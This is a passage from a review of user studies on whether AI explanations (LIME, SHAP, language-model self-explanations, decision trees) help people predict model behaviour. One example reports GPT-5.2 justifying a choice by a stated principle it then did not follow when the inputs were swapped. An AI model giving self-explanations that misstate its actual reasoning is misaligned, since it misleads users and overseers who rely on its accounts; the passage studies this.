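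Jalali and colleagues then showed everyone explanations of more cases near the boundary, including some that the model had got wrong, and repeated the questions about the same two apartments. Correct predictions rose to 31 of 48 with LIME (65%) and 23 of 44 with SHAP (52%). The researchers recommended including such cases in explanations, which is sensible because people can hardly learn where a model goes wrong from examples it got right. But everyone was answering for the second time, and no group repeated the questions without seeing the new cases, so practice may account for part of the rise. No group worked without explanations either, so the study did not measure how much LIME or SHAP helped.

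The participants' complaints point to specific problems. LIME describes a feature by a range, and one low-price apartment might have F1 between 0.26 and 0.36 while another had F1 below 0.26. Participants could not see why different ranges led to the same class. The SHAP charts changed scale from case to case, so a long bar could represent a tiny contribution. A reader who missed the numbers on the axis would think that a trivial feature had decided the output.

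Among SHAP users, people with more years in machine learning and data science scored higher, but among LIME users the less experienced scored higher, apparently because they took longer over the questions. Neither pattern is strong evidence, since only about two dozen people used each method. Without a baseline, the results also don't show whether experience changed how much the explanations helped. The LIME result does raise the possibility that a technical background could lower scores by making people confident enough to hurry.

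### Felt understanding before and after a test

The mismatch between difficulty and performance in Jalali and colleagues' study resembles the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil, who named the illusion, found that people rated their understanding of something like a crossbow lower after having to explain how it works. People can mistake being able to name the parts for knowing how they interact.

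In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people reading SHAP values. They tested 40 people recruited through a university mailing list, with a moderator watching by video, and 107 people online who had at least an undergraduate degree. The researchers call them non-technical users, though 8 of the 40 and 25 of the 107 said they had some practical knowledge of AI.

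Participants played private lenders on a loan website. A random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees, predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests. Red cells marked facts that raised the predicted risk above the average of 32%, and blue cells marked facts that lowered it. In one row, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could sort the table, load new requests, and enter an invented borrower to see the prediction.

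Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A 4 meant they thought they knew which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the effect of particular values and how features interact.

| Rating given after | Moderated group (40) | Online group (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
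| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The prediction test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall in. In the other two, they chose which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. So people had learned something, or had sensible ideas about who repays loans, but they still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong.

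Taking the test did not lower anyone's confidence much, but ratings fell when Chromik and colleagues showed people how many answers they had got right. In the moderated group, ratings had also fallen earlier, when people had to write down how the model worked, the effect Rozenblit and Keil described. The online group spent less time writing, and their ratings hardly changed at that point. Their later drop shows that their earlier ratings were too high, but it is weaker evidence for the illusion, because almost anyone who learns that they got fewer than three out of eight right will lower their opinion of their own understanding.

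Explanations raised the online group's rating of its own understanding from 4.33 to 4.75. We don't know whether they raised actual understanding, because nobody took the prediction test before seeing the explanations. By the end, people rated their understanding lower than they had before they saw any explanation.

Technical training may not prevent this. Chromik and colleagues cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took charts from explanation tools at face value and failed to use them to find faults in the data or model.

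### How people use attributions

These studies measured how well people predicted but did not record how they reasoned. Hase and Bansal, for example, could only suggest why some explanations had failed. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates from various subjects to think aloud as they predicted a model's output. Each model used five attributes to classify wines, forest land or people's incomes, with neutral labels such as "Label 1".

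Each student worked through two sets of ten cases. In sets with explanations, the student predicted the model's output, saw the explanation and predicted again, then learned the actual output. Some explanations were attributions, which used bars in two colours to show which label each attribute favoured. Others used bars to show only each attribute's importance, not which label it favoured.

When they could see the attributions, all the students came to add up the bars for each label and choose the label with the larger total. Most took shortcuts, such as looking at the longest bar or counting the bars of each colour, and considered the smaller bars only when the case looked close.

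Looking only at the longest bar and counting the bars on each side are both most likely to fail near the decision boundary. Suppose a wine's bars are +0.30 for alcohol, +0.10 for sulphates, −0.20 for vinegar taint, −0.15 for pH and −0.10 for a fifth attribute, with positive numbers favouring Label 2. They add up to −0.05, so if the starting value is neutral, the model outputs Label 1. Someone who looks only at the longest bar will predict Label 2. Counting gives the right answer here, because three of the five bars favour Label 1. But if the last bar were −0.01, the total would be +0.04 and the model would output Label 2, even though three bars would still favour Label 1.

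Adding up the bars is a case of answer leakage, because it requires no knowledge of how the model treats alcohol.

When the bars were hidden, the students had to reconstruct them. One student remembered that a pH of 3.9 had counted strongly against a label, and then had to decide whether a middling pH would do the same. This requires remembering earlier bars and judging how far their effects extend, while students who can see the bars only need to add them up. Scores with and without the explanation in view therefore measure quite different skills.

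Students used the importance bars in three ways. Some looked at the attributes with the longest bars and tried to recall an earlier case with similar values. Others worked out from experience which label a high value of each attribute favoured, such as Label 2 for sulphates, and then added up the bars as if they were attributions. The third strategy was to compare the bars without considering the wine's attribute values. One student decided that the output was Label 1 whenever vinegar taint had a longer bar than alcohol. This is a poor rule because an attribute can be important both when its value is high and when it is low, with opposite effects on the output.

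Students without explanations picked one or two attributes that seemed to matter and ignored the rest. Some students with explanations ended up doing the same. One student tried to use the importance bars, found that they sometimes led to wrong predictions, and stopped using them. An ordinary experiment would still count such a student in the explanation group.

### Turning the strategies into a simulated user

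Bin Rawshan and colleagues wrote a program for each strategy, to act as a simulated user. The programs are based on a theory that people decide by recalling similar past cases. Each remembered case gets a weight:

weight = e^(−αd) × t^(−λ)

Here d is how much the remembered case differs from the new one, and t is how long ago the person saw it. The numbers α and λ control how quickly the weight falls as d and t increase. Cases that are too old have zero weight. The probability of predicting Label 2 is the total weight of the remembered Label 2 cases divided by the total weight of all remembered cases.

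Suppose α is 1 and λ is 0.5, and a student remembers one Label 1 wine and one Label 2 wine. She saw the Label 1 wine four steps ago, and it differs from the new wine by 0.5, so its weight is 0.61 for similarity times 0.5 for recency, or about 0.30. She saw the Label 2 wine one step ago, and it differs by 1, so its weight is about 0.37. The program predicts Label 2 with a probability of 55%, although the Label 1 wine is the better match. A person with a short memory can make the same mistake, however good the explanation was.

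The strategies differ in which attributes count towards d. Students without explanations compare the same few attributes every time, while students with importance bars compare whichever attributes have the longest bars in the current case. Bin Rawshan and colleagues then collected predictions from a larger group and reported that their programs matched people's choices better than ordinary machine learning models did. Different strategies often lead to the same answer, so close agreement doesn't prove that people reason this way, but the think-aloud comments are separate evidence that they do.

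### Weights, attributions and rules in a counterfactual question

The format of an explanation matters even more when people have to say what change would alter the output. In the slider task of *Rules or Weights?*, for example, the method participants can use to find the point where the output changes depends on the information in the explanation.

Take a loan applicant who earns 30,000, owes 9,000 and has been in the same job for two years. Suppose the model is linear and approves anyone with a total of zero or more, with income and debt in thousands:

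total = 0.02 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.05 × years in job

The total is 0.60 − 0.90 + 0.10 = −0.20, so the model rejects the application. To find the debt at which the output flips, the participant divides the shortfall of 0.20 by the weight of 0.10. The debt has to fall by 2,000, to 7,000.

An attribution is less useful here. If it gives −0.5 for debt, the participant knows the debt counted heavily against the applicant, but not how much each thousand counted. A SHAP value compares the output for this applicant with an average, so −0.5 is not how much the total would rise if the debt disappeared. The participant needs to see several applicants with different debts to estimate the debt at which the output changes.

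A decision tree shows the thresholds directly. Suppose a tree first checks debt and approves everyone at 8,000 or less, then rejects anyone else whose income is below 35,000. The applicant has debt above 8,000 and income below 35,000, so the tree rejects the application. A participant who wants to change the output by lowering the debt can read off 8,000 without any arithmetic. In a larger tree, changing the result of the first test may lead to a different series of tests, and she has to follow each new branch to its end.

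Rules also become harder to use as their number grows. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite experiments by Lage and colleagues in which lay participants predicted the output of decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. Their performance depended on the size of the set and the number of separate ideas they had to keep in mind. Short rules avoid the arithmetic that a linear model requires, but a long list of them can be as hard to work through as a linear model with eight weights.

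## Language models that explain their own answers

Someone using eight feature weights has to multiply and add to predict a model's output. A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which people without technical training can read as easily as programmers can, so self-explanations might help a wider range of people predict a model. In Hong and Roth's experiment, however, the explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. Researchers have found much larger gains when a language model makes the predictions instead of a person, but those gains may not carry over to people.

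### From one question to the next

Chen, Zhong and colleagues adapted counterfactual simulation to language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. Participants read a question, the model's answer and the model's explanation of that answer, then predict how the model will answer a changed version of the question.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT, a sandwich containing bacon, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, and it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered the opposite.

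With a loan model, an experimenter can lower the debt and leave every other input unchanged. A question in English has no separate inputs to adjust, so someone has to write a new question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues had language models write ten new questions for each explanation of a yes/no answer. Mechanical Turk workers judged that the explanation implied an answer to about 59% of these questions, and the study counted only those.

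In 2023, workers who read explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly predicted the models' answers to those questions about 80% of the time. The researchers considered this low because each question had only two possible answers. Predictions were 5.5 percentage points more accurate with GPT-4's explanations than with GPT-3.5's. They were no more accurate when the model reasoned step by step before answering than when it justified its answer afterward. Nobody made predictions without explanations, so the 80% figure doesn't show whether the explanations helped.

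People also rated how plausible the explanations were. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well an explanation predicted the model's other answers, although the raters agreed with each other moderately well (0.39). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make it more predictable.

### Twenty-eight volunteers and seven kinds of changed question

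Hong and Roth added the missing baseline in January 2026. They used StrategyQA, the same collection of yes/no questions, each of which takes several facts to answer. They chose 50 that GPT-4 had answered and explained, and changed each one in seven ways.

For three of the seven, they asked a language model to write a follow-up question whose answer it could confidently guess. The other four draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of what people expect from each other in conversation, such as relevance and enough information. One of these, the presupposition flip, changes a condition that the original answer depended on.

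For example, one original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered "no". In the changed question, someone had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. In the first round, a volunteer saw both questions and GPT-4's answer to the original. She rated her confidence from 1 to 5, predicted whether GPT-4 would answer "yes" or "no" to the changed question, and wrote a short justification.

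In the second round she also saw GPT-4's explanation that Oscars differ from bowling pins in shape, weight and purpose, and that the game would probably damage them. This explanation supports either prediction, because the shape and weight are no longer a problem but the Oscars are still awards that a bowling ball could damage.

The table gives simulation accuracy for each kind of change, based on 100 predictions per round.

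| Change to the question | Example | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | – | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | – | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | – | 58% | 58% |
| Presupposition flip | The Oscars now match the pins | 36% | 40% |
| Added context | The possible pet is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Substituted word | "Car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
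| Changed quantity | "All birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Overall, as published | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

### Fifteen more correct predictions

Across all rows of the table, volunteers made 430 correct predictions out of 700 without explanations and 445 with them, a gain of about one correct prediction for every two volunteers.

Hong and Roth reported no significance test for this gain. Under a standard test for paired answers, it would be significant only if fewer than about 60 of the 700 predictions changed between the rounds, and they did not report how many did. That test would also be too lenient, because each volunteer gave about 25 of the answers. Practice may also explain some or all of the improvement, as in Hase and Bansal's two-round test.

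On the questions written by language models, volunteers got 160 of 300 right without explanations and 159 with them. These questions were meant to have predictable answers, but volunteers did little better than guessing. All of the gain from explanations came from the other four types of question.

Volunteers scored highest on the types where the model's answer changed least often. Across Hong and Roth's larger set of questions, the answer stayed the same about 65% of the time after added context and about 60% after a substituted word or changed quantity. For the language models' questions, it stayed the same only about half the time. Someone who always predicted the original answer would therefore have done better than chance on some types but not on others.

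Presupposition flips were the hardest, and accuracy on them was worse than guessing even with explanations. The instructions suggested that people might expect the opposite answer when a question reversed a condition, but GPT-4's answers may often not have followed that pattern. One volunteer noticed that an explanation about buying a Boeing 737-800 applied only "if all conditions align". The changed question altered one of those conditions, and the explanation didn't indicate whether that mattered.

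The volunteers' written justifications show how an explanation could help. One person read in an explanation that the National School Lunch Program and similar schemes provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and inferred that few students are guaranteed a lunch. Hong and Roth give this as an example where the explanation contained a criterion the model also applied to the changed question.

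Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, but the comparison did not determine the model's next answer. Hong and Roth use this case to show how a persuasive detail can lead someone to abandon a correct first prediction. They chose such cases by hand, so the examples don't show how often explanations helped or misled people.

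Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 (3 meant "moderately confident" and 4 meant "confident"), but more than a third of the predictions were still wrong.

Hong and Roth claim in their abstract that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for language models. The human results don't support this, since accuracy fell for one type of question and stayed the same for another. In the body of the paper, they call the improvements "modest and uneven", which is closer to the results, but even a modest benefit for people remains unproven.

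Part of the difficulty may come from the model itself. A price formula always gives the same output for the same apartment, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. If a model answers "yes" on 80% of runs, someone who knows this and predicts "yes" will still be wrong 20% of the time when the test uses a single run.

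### What the volunteers knew

The 28 volunteers were bachelor's, master's and doctoral students, generally interested in AI research. Eighteen said they were very familiar with language models or used them often, but only two had in-depth knowledge of explainable AI. Hong and Roth did not compare volunteers by expertise, and they could have learned little from comparing two people with 26. They acknowledged that their results might not apply to people with other levels of expertise.

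Computing background could matter here for different reasons than it does with LIME or SHAP. These explanations are in ordinary language, like the paragraph about bowling pins, so reading them takes no technical training. But someone who knows that language models often contradict themselves might rely less on an explanation and avoid mistakes like the one about police officers. The same caution might stop them from using a good explanation. Hong and Roth's results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

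### Simulated users and the option not to guess

Simulated users are attractive because they are cheap. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o mini, a small language model, for about $7. They wrote that simulated users don't replace human studies but can approximate their results at a much larger scale.

Hong and Roth gave their prediction test to two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo as a weaker simulated user and GPT-4.1 as a stronger one. Explanations improved the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger model's by about 15, compared with 2 for the volunteers.

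Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The simulated users could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose. A simulated user's accuracy is therefore a product of two numbers:

accuracy = share of questions attempted × accuracy on those questions

The table shows both numbers for one combination, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations with changed questions also written by GPT-4. The last row shows the accuracy calculated as if each simulated user had tossed a coin for the questions it skipped.

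| | Weaker, without explanations | Weaker, with explanations | Stronger, without explanations | Stronger, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 56.6% | 91.4% | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Correct when attempted | 84.3% | 88.2% | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Correct overall | 47.6% | 80.7% | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| Correct overall, with coin tosses | 69% | 85% | 78% | 85% |

The weaker simulated user gained 33 points here, but about 29 of them came from attempting more questions. When it attempted a question, it was right nearly as often without the explanation as with it. If coin tosses had decided the skipped questions, its gain would have been about 16 points, and the stronger user's would have fallen from 15 to about 7. Both gains would still be well above the volunteers' gain of one point on questions written by GPT-4.

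The averages are also approximate, because some of the published figures can't be right. One row lists the weaker simulated user as attempting 33.2% of the questions but answering 35.8% of all questions correctly.

A simulated user might still be a good substitute if it made the same predictions as people. Hong and Roth report that the weaker simulated user's predictions matched people's on 60.1% of shared questions without explanations and 59.1% with them. For the stronger simulated user, the match rates for the seven question types average about 57% both with and without explanations. Two people answering "yes" or "no" by coin toss would agree 50% of the time.

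Chen, Zhong and colleagues had reported much closer agreement in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.50 between one person and another. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, 60% agreement would be only 0.20 on that scale. The tasks differed, though. The Mechanical Turk workers had to decide what an explanation implied, which leaves less room for disagreement than predicting the model's output by any means available.

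### Programs trained on the participants' task

A simulated user can also be a small machine learning program instead of a language model. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained such a program on the information a participant would see, then tested it on new cases, in tests they called SimEvals. If the program does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains little that would help a person with the task.

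They compared the programs with people on two prediction tasks. For the first, they used Hase and Bansal's results on the income data. For the second, they recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, 20 per condition, and asked them whether raising a particular feature would raise the model's output.

| Task | Explanation | Program, 16 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
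| Predict the output | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| Predict the output | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of raising a feature | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| Predict the effect of raising a feature | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| Predict the effect of raising a feature | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |

The first comparison is less direct than it appears. Chen and colleagues present the human figures as forward simulation results, but those figures match Hase and Bansal's combined results for the forward and counterfactual tests. The program could also see the explanation for each test case, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants could not in the forward test.

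The second comparison is fairer because the people and the programs worked on the same kind of item. LIME improved people's accuracy by about 21 points, as much as Grad-CAM did in Colin and colleagues' wolf task. A LIME weight estimates which way the output moves when the feature increases, so a participant who learns to read its sign has the answer. A SHAP value doesn't reliably show this. The workers were not chosen for technical training, so lay participants can benefit considerably from feature attributions when they can read the answer directly from the numbers. But results varied widely between individuals, and Chen and colleagues believe many but not all of the workers learned to use LIME.

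In a third task, participants had to detect a fault in a model's training data. SHAP was useful to both the programs and people, and LIME was much less useful to both. The programs therefore identified the more useful method even when it changed with the task, but they were a much poorer guide to how well people would do. With LIME, a program was right 94.5% of the time after 16 examples, while people were right 69.4% of the time after 15. The program's score shows that the information is there, but a person still has to find it and work out how to use it. Chen and colleagues recommended such programs for choosing which explanations to test on people, not for replacing those tests.

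### Predictions that don't depend on the explanation

A program trained from scratch has only the information the experimenters give it, but a language model has prior knowledge, so the true-label confound becomes a problem again. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché and colleagues found that simulated users mostly made the same predictions with explanations as without them. On film reviews, the predictions matched the true label nearly 100% of the time, whatever explanation the simulated user had seen.

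In one test, a poor explanation worked as well as a better one. A model had to classify people as dentists, physicians or surgeons from their biographies. For the dentists, one explanation method produced words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another produced "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty". The simulated user's average accuracy was 71.2% with either method. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where an explanation can add more.

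Poché and colleagues were careful not to conclude that simulated users ignore explanations. The explanations they tested may have contained little that a language model didn't already know. Either way, the score would be a poor guide to how much the same explanation would help a person who knew less about the subject.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth found larger gains with questions about a passage. Step-by-step reasoning added 18 to 24 points, and justifications written after the answer added 3 to 4. In their January study, the two kinds were about equally useful to simulated users, so the advantage of step-by-step reasoning can depend on the test.

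In one example, a simulated user predicted that a model would give a founding date for the Office of Eastern Medicine. It correctly changed its prediction to "no answer" after the model's reasoning supplied a fact about the passage, which mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Hong and Roth left open how closely such results match human thinking.

### Newer models

The volunteers read explanations by GPT-4, a model from 2023. Better models might give better explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but only with simulated users.

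Mayne and colleagues also made the follow-up questions differently. In one example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which isn't in the explanation. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by turning records from real datasets, such as descriptions of heart patients, into questions. Each follow-up question used another record that differed from the first in one or two facts.

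Self-explanations improved the simulated users' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. Because a high baseline leaves less room for improvement, Mayne and colleagues also calculated what share of the possible gain the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the normalised gain is the 8-point rise divided by the 30 points that separated 70% from perfect accuracy, or 27%. The normalised gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 36.5%. The volunteers who read GPT-4's explanations had a normalised gain of about 5%, though on different questions.

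A model's own explanation also improved predictions more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. However, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five simulated users to the wrong prediction.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car should do if going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A person who believed the explanation would have wrongly predicted that it would go straight again, as the simulated users did.

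### A weaker language model is not a less trained person

In Hong and Roth's January study, explanations helped the weaker simulated user about twice as much as the stronger one. In the combination shown above, both reached about 81% with explanations, and the weaker one gained more because it started lower. It started lower mainly because it skipped 43% of the questions, compared with 23% for the stronger one. These rates reflect how readily each program guesses when it is unsure, and the volunteers could not skip questions, so the larger gain doesn't show that explanations help people more if they have less training.

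The difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 is also unlike the difference between a lay participant and a programmer. Both models can write code, and GPT-4.1 is better at a wide range of tasks, including answering the questions themselves. By contrast, a person without a computing background may know more than a programmer about Moroccan food or school lunches, and that knowledge could matter more in this test than technical training.

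Weaker language models do not always gain more from explanations either. Poché and colleagues compared four simulated users, and three made small gains with explanations. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with them. It was also worse than the others at predicting the model, which the researchers thought might be a sign of lower ability.

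## A simulated self-driving car: the effect of computer science experience

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) tested 231 people from Mechanical Turk, 46 of whom reported some computer science experience. The participants predicted what a simulated self-driving car would do next. They then read the car's rules as a decision tree, a program or one of two kinds of text, and predicted again.

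People predicted the car's behavior better with the tree explanation than with the text one, but rated the text as more useful. The tree's advantage was much larger for people with computer science experience. It is not entirely clear from the published results how large the advantage was for everyone else.

### A car that follows a small decision tree

The car drives on a three-lane highway where all traffic moves in the same direction. An earlier project with the same simulation, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), describes each situation by the positions and speeds of the four cars closest to the self-driving car. The car's policy, meaning the rules that determine its next action, is a decision tree.

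Tambwekar and Gombolay took this policy from a collection of 200 that people had written for the highway car. Tambwekar (2024) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Human-Centered Specification and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Interactions*, that people built each tree by filling in up to 15 boxes with questions and actions. The chosen tree uses all 15 boxes, with seven yes/no questions and eight endpoints, and every path to an action passes through three questions.

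The tree contains the car's complete rules, unlike a LIME or SHAP explanation, so someone who judges the traffic correctly and follows the rules will predict every action. The four formats contain the same information, so a difference between them should come from how easily people can read and apply each one. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, by contrast, LIME and Anchor gave people different facts about the model.

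An exact explanation is possible because the policy is a small decision tree. Tambwekar and Gombolay are interested in differentiable decision trees, a kind of neural network that can be trained by trial and error and then converted into an ordinary tree.

### One rule in four formats

A smaller, invented policy with three questions shows how the formats differ. As a decision tree, it looks like this:

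```
                    Is a car close ahead?
                   /                     \
                 yes                      no
                 /                          \
     Is the left lane clear?      Are we in the right lane?
        /             \              /              \
      yes              no          yes               no
      /                 \          /                  \
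  move left        slow down   speed up          move right
```

As a program, it is a set of nested conditions:

```
if car_close_ahead:
    if left_lane_clear:
        move_left
    else:
        slow_down
else:
    if in_right_lane:
        speed_up
    else:
        move_right
```

For the basic text, a template turned the tree into a paragraph. The invented policy would read roughly as follows:

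> If there is a car close ahead, check whether the left lane is clear. If the left lane is clear, move left. If the left lane is not clear, slow down. If there is not a car close ahead, check whether the car is in the right lane. If the car is in the right lane, speed up. If the car is not in the right lane, move right.

The modified text used simpler language and indentation:

```
When another car is close ahead:
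    The car moves left if the left lane is clear.
    The car slows down if the left lane is blocked.
When no other car is close ahead:
    The car speeds up if it is in the right lane.
    The car moves right if it is in another lane.
```

Suppose a slow car is ahead and the left lane is blocked. A reader using the tree answers "yes" and then "no", reaches "slow down", and doesn't have to look at the right half. A reader using the paragraph has to find the sentence that applies and remember which earlier condition it belongs to, which gets harder with the eight endpoints of the real policy. The program has the same structure as the tree, but its reader has to know that each "else" belongs to the "if" directly above it at the same indentation. Programmers already know this, and Tambwekar and Gombolay included the program partly to see whether programmers would do better with it.

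### The same four clips, twice

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. Some saw a video that ended with the car reaching a finish line, and the others saw one that ended with a crash. The car followed the same policy in both videos, and participants could replay their video throughout the study.

Participants then watched four eight-second clips. After each one, they chose the car's next series of actions from five options, including "none of the above". They also rated their confidence. One option Tambwekar and Gombolay mention is "maintain speed and crash into the car ahead", so it was risky to assume that the car would drive sensibly.

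In the second phase, participants answered the same questions about the same clips, this time with an explanation of the car's policy in one of the four formats. Each person saw only one format, with about 58 people per format. The explanation stayed available while they answered, so they didn't need to rely on memory. It didn't state the answer for any clip, but a careful reader could work it out.

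### A score that counts confidence

The main score combines accuracy with confidence:

score = (sum of c × δ after the explanation) − (sum of c × δ before it)

Here δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The confidence c is 0.2 for "not confident", 0.4 for "slightly", 0.6 for "moderately", 0.8 for "very" and 1 for "extremely confident". Each sum covers the four clips, so it lies between −4 and +4, and the score lies between −8 and +8.

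The table works through the score of an invented participant.

| Clip | Before the explanation | c × δ | After the explanation | c × δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong, moderately confident | −0.6 | Right, very confident | +0.8 |
| 2 | Right, slightly confident | +0.4 | Right, very confident | +0.8 |
| 3 | Wrong, slightly confident | −0.4 | Wrong, very confident | −0.8 |
| 4 | Right, moderately confident | +0.6 | Right, extremely confident | +1.0 |
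| Sum | | 0.0 | | +1.8 |

Her score is 1.8 − 0.0 = 1.8. She went from two correct predictions to three and became more confident in the two that were already correct. She lost 0.4 points on the third clip, where she became more confident in a wrong answer.

The 2023 preprint, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, has the same formula but swaps the definitions of δ, so that the "after" term refers to answers given before the explanation. Using those definitions would multiply her confidence in one phase by her correctness in the other, giving −1.0 even though she had improved. The journal version and Tambwekar's thesis define the terms as above. The results are the same in all three, so the mistake seems to be in the preprint's wording, not the calculations.

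Because the score includes confidence, it can change when accuracy doesn't. If a participant gets the same three of four clips right both times, and their confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on every clip, their score rises by 0.4 points. If they get only one right both times, the same rise in confidence lowers their score by 0.4. This is a sensible way to penalise the false confidence that Hong and Roth's volunteers showed, but it means that a change in score can't be read directly as a change in the number of correct answers. As a rough guide, changing one answer from wrong to right while staying moderately confident adds 1.2 points.

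### Trees helped people predict better than text did

Tambwekar and Gombolay used regression to estimate the differences between formats while adjusting for other variables. They report that, compared with modified text, trees raised the score by 2.52 points (standard error 0.56) and programs raised it by 1.41 (standard error 0.56). By the rough guide above, the 2.52-point difference corresponds to about two of the four questions.

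In the second phase, people given trees made 1.26 more correct predictions than people given modified text, and 1.14 more than people given basic text. The researchers had simplified and indented the modified text to make it easier to understand, but this seems not to have improved predictions.

A lead of more than one question out of four would be about 30 percentage points, which is larger than Grad-CAM's benefit in Colin and colleagues' wolf task. But the standard errors, about 0.36, are too large to have come from a simple comparison of everyone who saw each format. With 58 people per group, standard errors that large would occur only if nearly half of each group got all four questions right and nearly everyone else got all four wrong. The estimates probably come from a more complex model, where they apply to only some of the participants.

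A third measure adds up each person's confidence in their correct predictions and ignores the wrong ones. On this measure, scores were 0.57 points higher with trees than with modified text (standard error 0.17) and 0.48 points higher than with basic text (standard error 0.16). These standard errors are plausible for a comparison of all participants. For people who were very confident, 0.57 points is equivalent to about 0.7 of a question, or 18 percentage points. The finding that trees worked better on average is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

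### Text got better ratings

After making their predictions, participants filled in a questionnaire adapted from research on online services. They rated statements about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and intention to use, such as "This explainable agent would be easy to use".

They rated modified text as more useful than trees (p < 0.05) and programs (p < 0.001). They also rated programs lower than all three other formats on ease of use, and lower than modified text on intention to use. No format had a significant effect on trust.

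Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that people found text significantly more usable than trees, even though they predicted better with trees. The ratings clearly support the claim that text was more usable than programs, but the evidence reported for text over trees is one significant difference in usefulness, between modified text and trees. Trees were among the formats rated easier to use than programs. The questionnaire asked about the "explainable agent" as a whole, so some people may have been rating the car as well as the explanation.

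Watching the car crash lowered people's ratings of their attitude towards it but didn't affect their prediction scores. Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference to either.

Participants' comments suggest why some disliked the program. One called it "functionally useless", and another said it made them second-guess their first answer. One person thought some sentences in the modified text could have been combined, and another preferred to learn visually and ignored the text. A participant who saw the tree said it helped them focus on the other car that mattered most to the decision. In the preprint, Tambwekar and Gombolay also quote someone who struggled with the tree and wanted an animation showing the rules at work.

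The same research group found a similar gap when people made decisions. In a later experiment that Tambwekar describes, participants directed a car through a simulated city, with advice from an AI system at each intersection. They preferred explanations in words to decision trees and highlighted images, and they took longer to read the trees. But they made more consecutive mistakes with words than with trees. Each explanation in words was a single sentence justifying one direction, so the explanations were not equally complete.

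Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability*, report that some participants strongly preferred explanation formats that most did not. They argue against giving everyone the format most people prefer.

### Did trees do worse than text for inexperienced people?

Participants rated their computer science experience on a four-point scale from "very inexperienced" to "very experienced". Tambwekar and Gombolay report that people with little experience had "significantly improved relative prediction scores" with modified text compared with trees (estimate −2.16, standard error 0.61). The estimate for modified text compared with programs is −1.44, with the same standard error.

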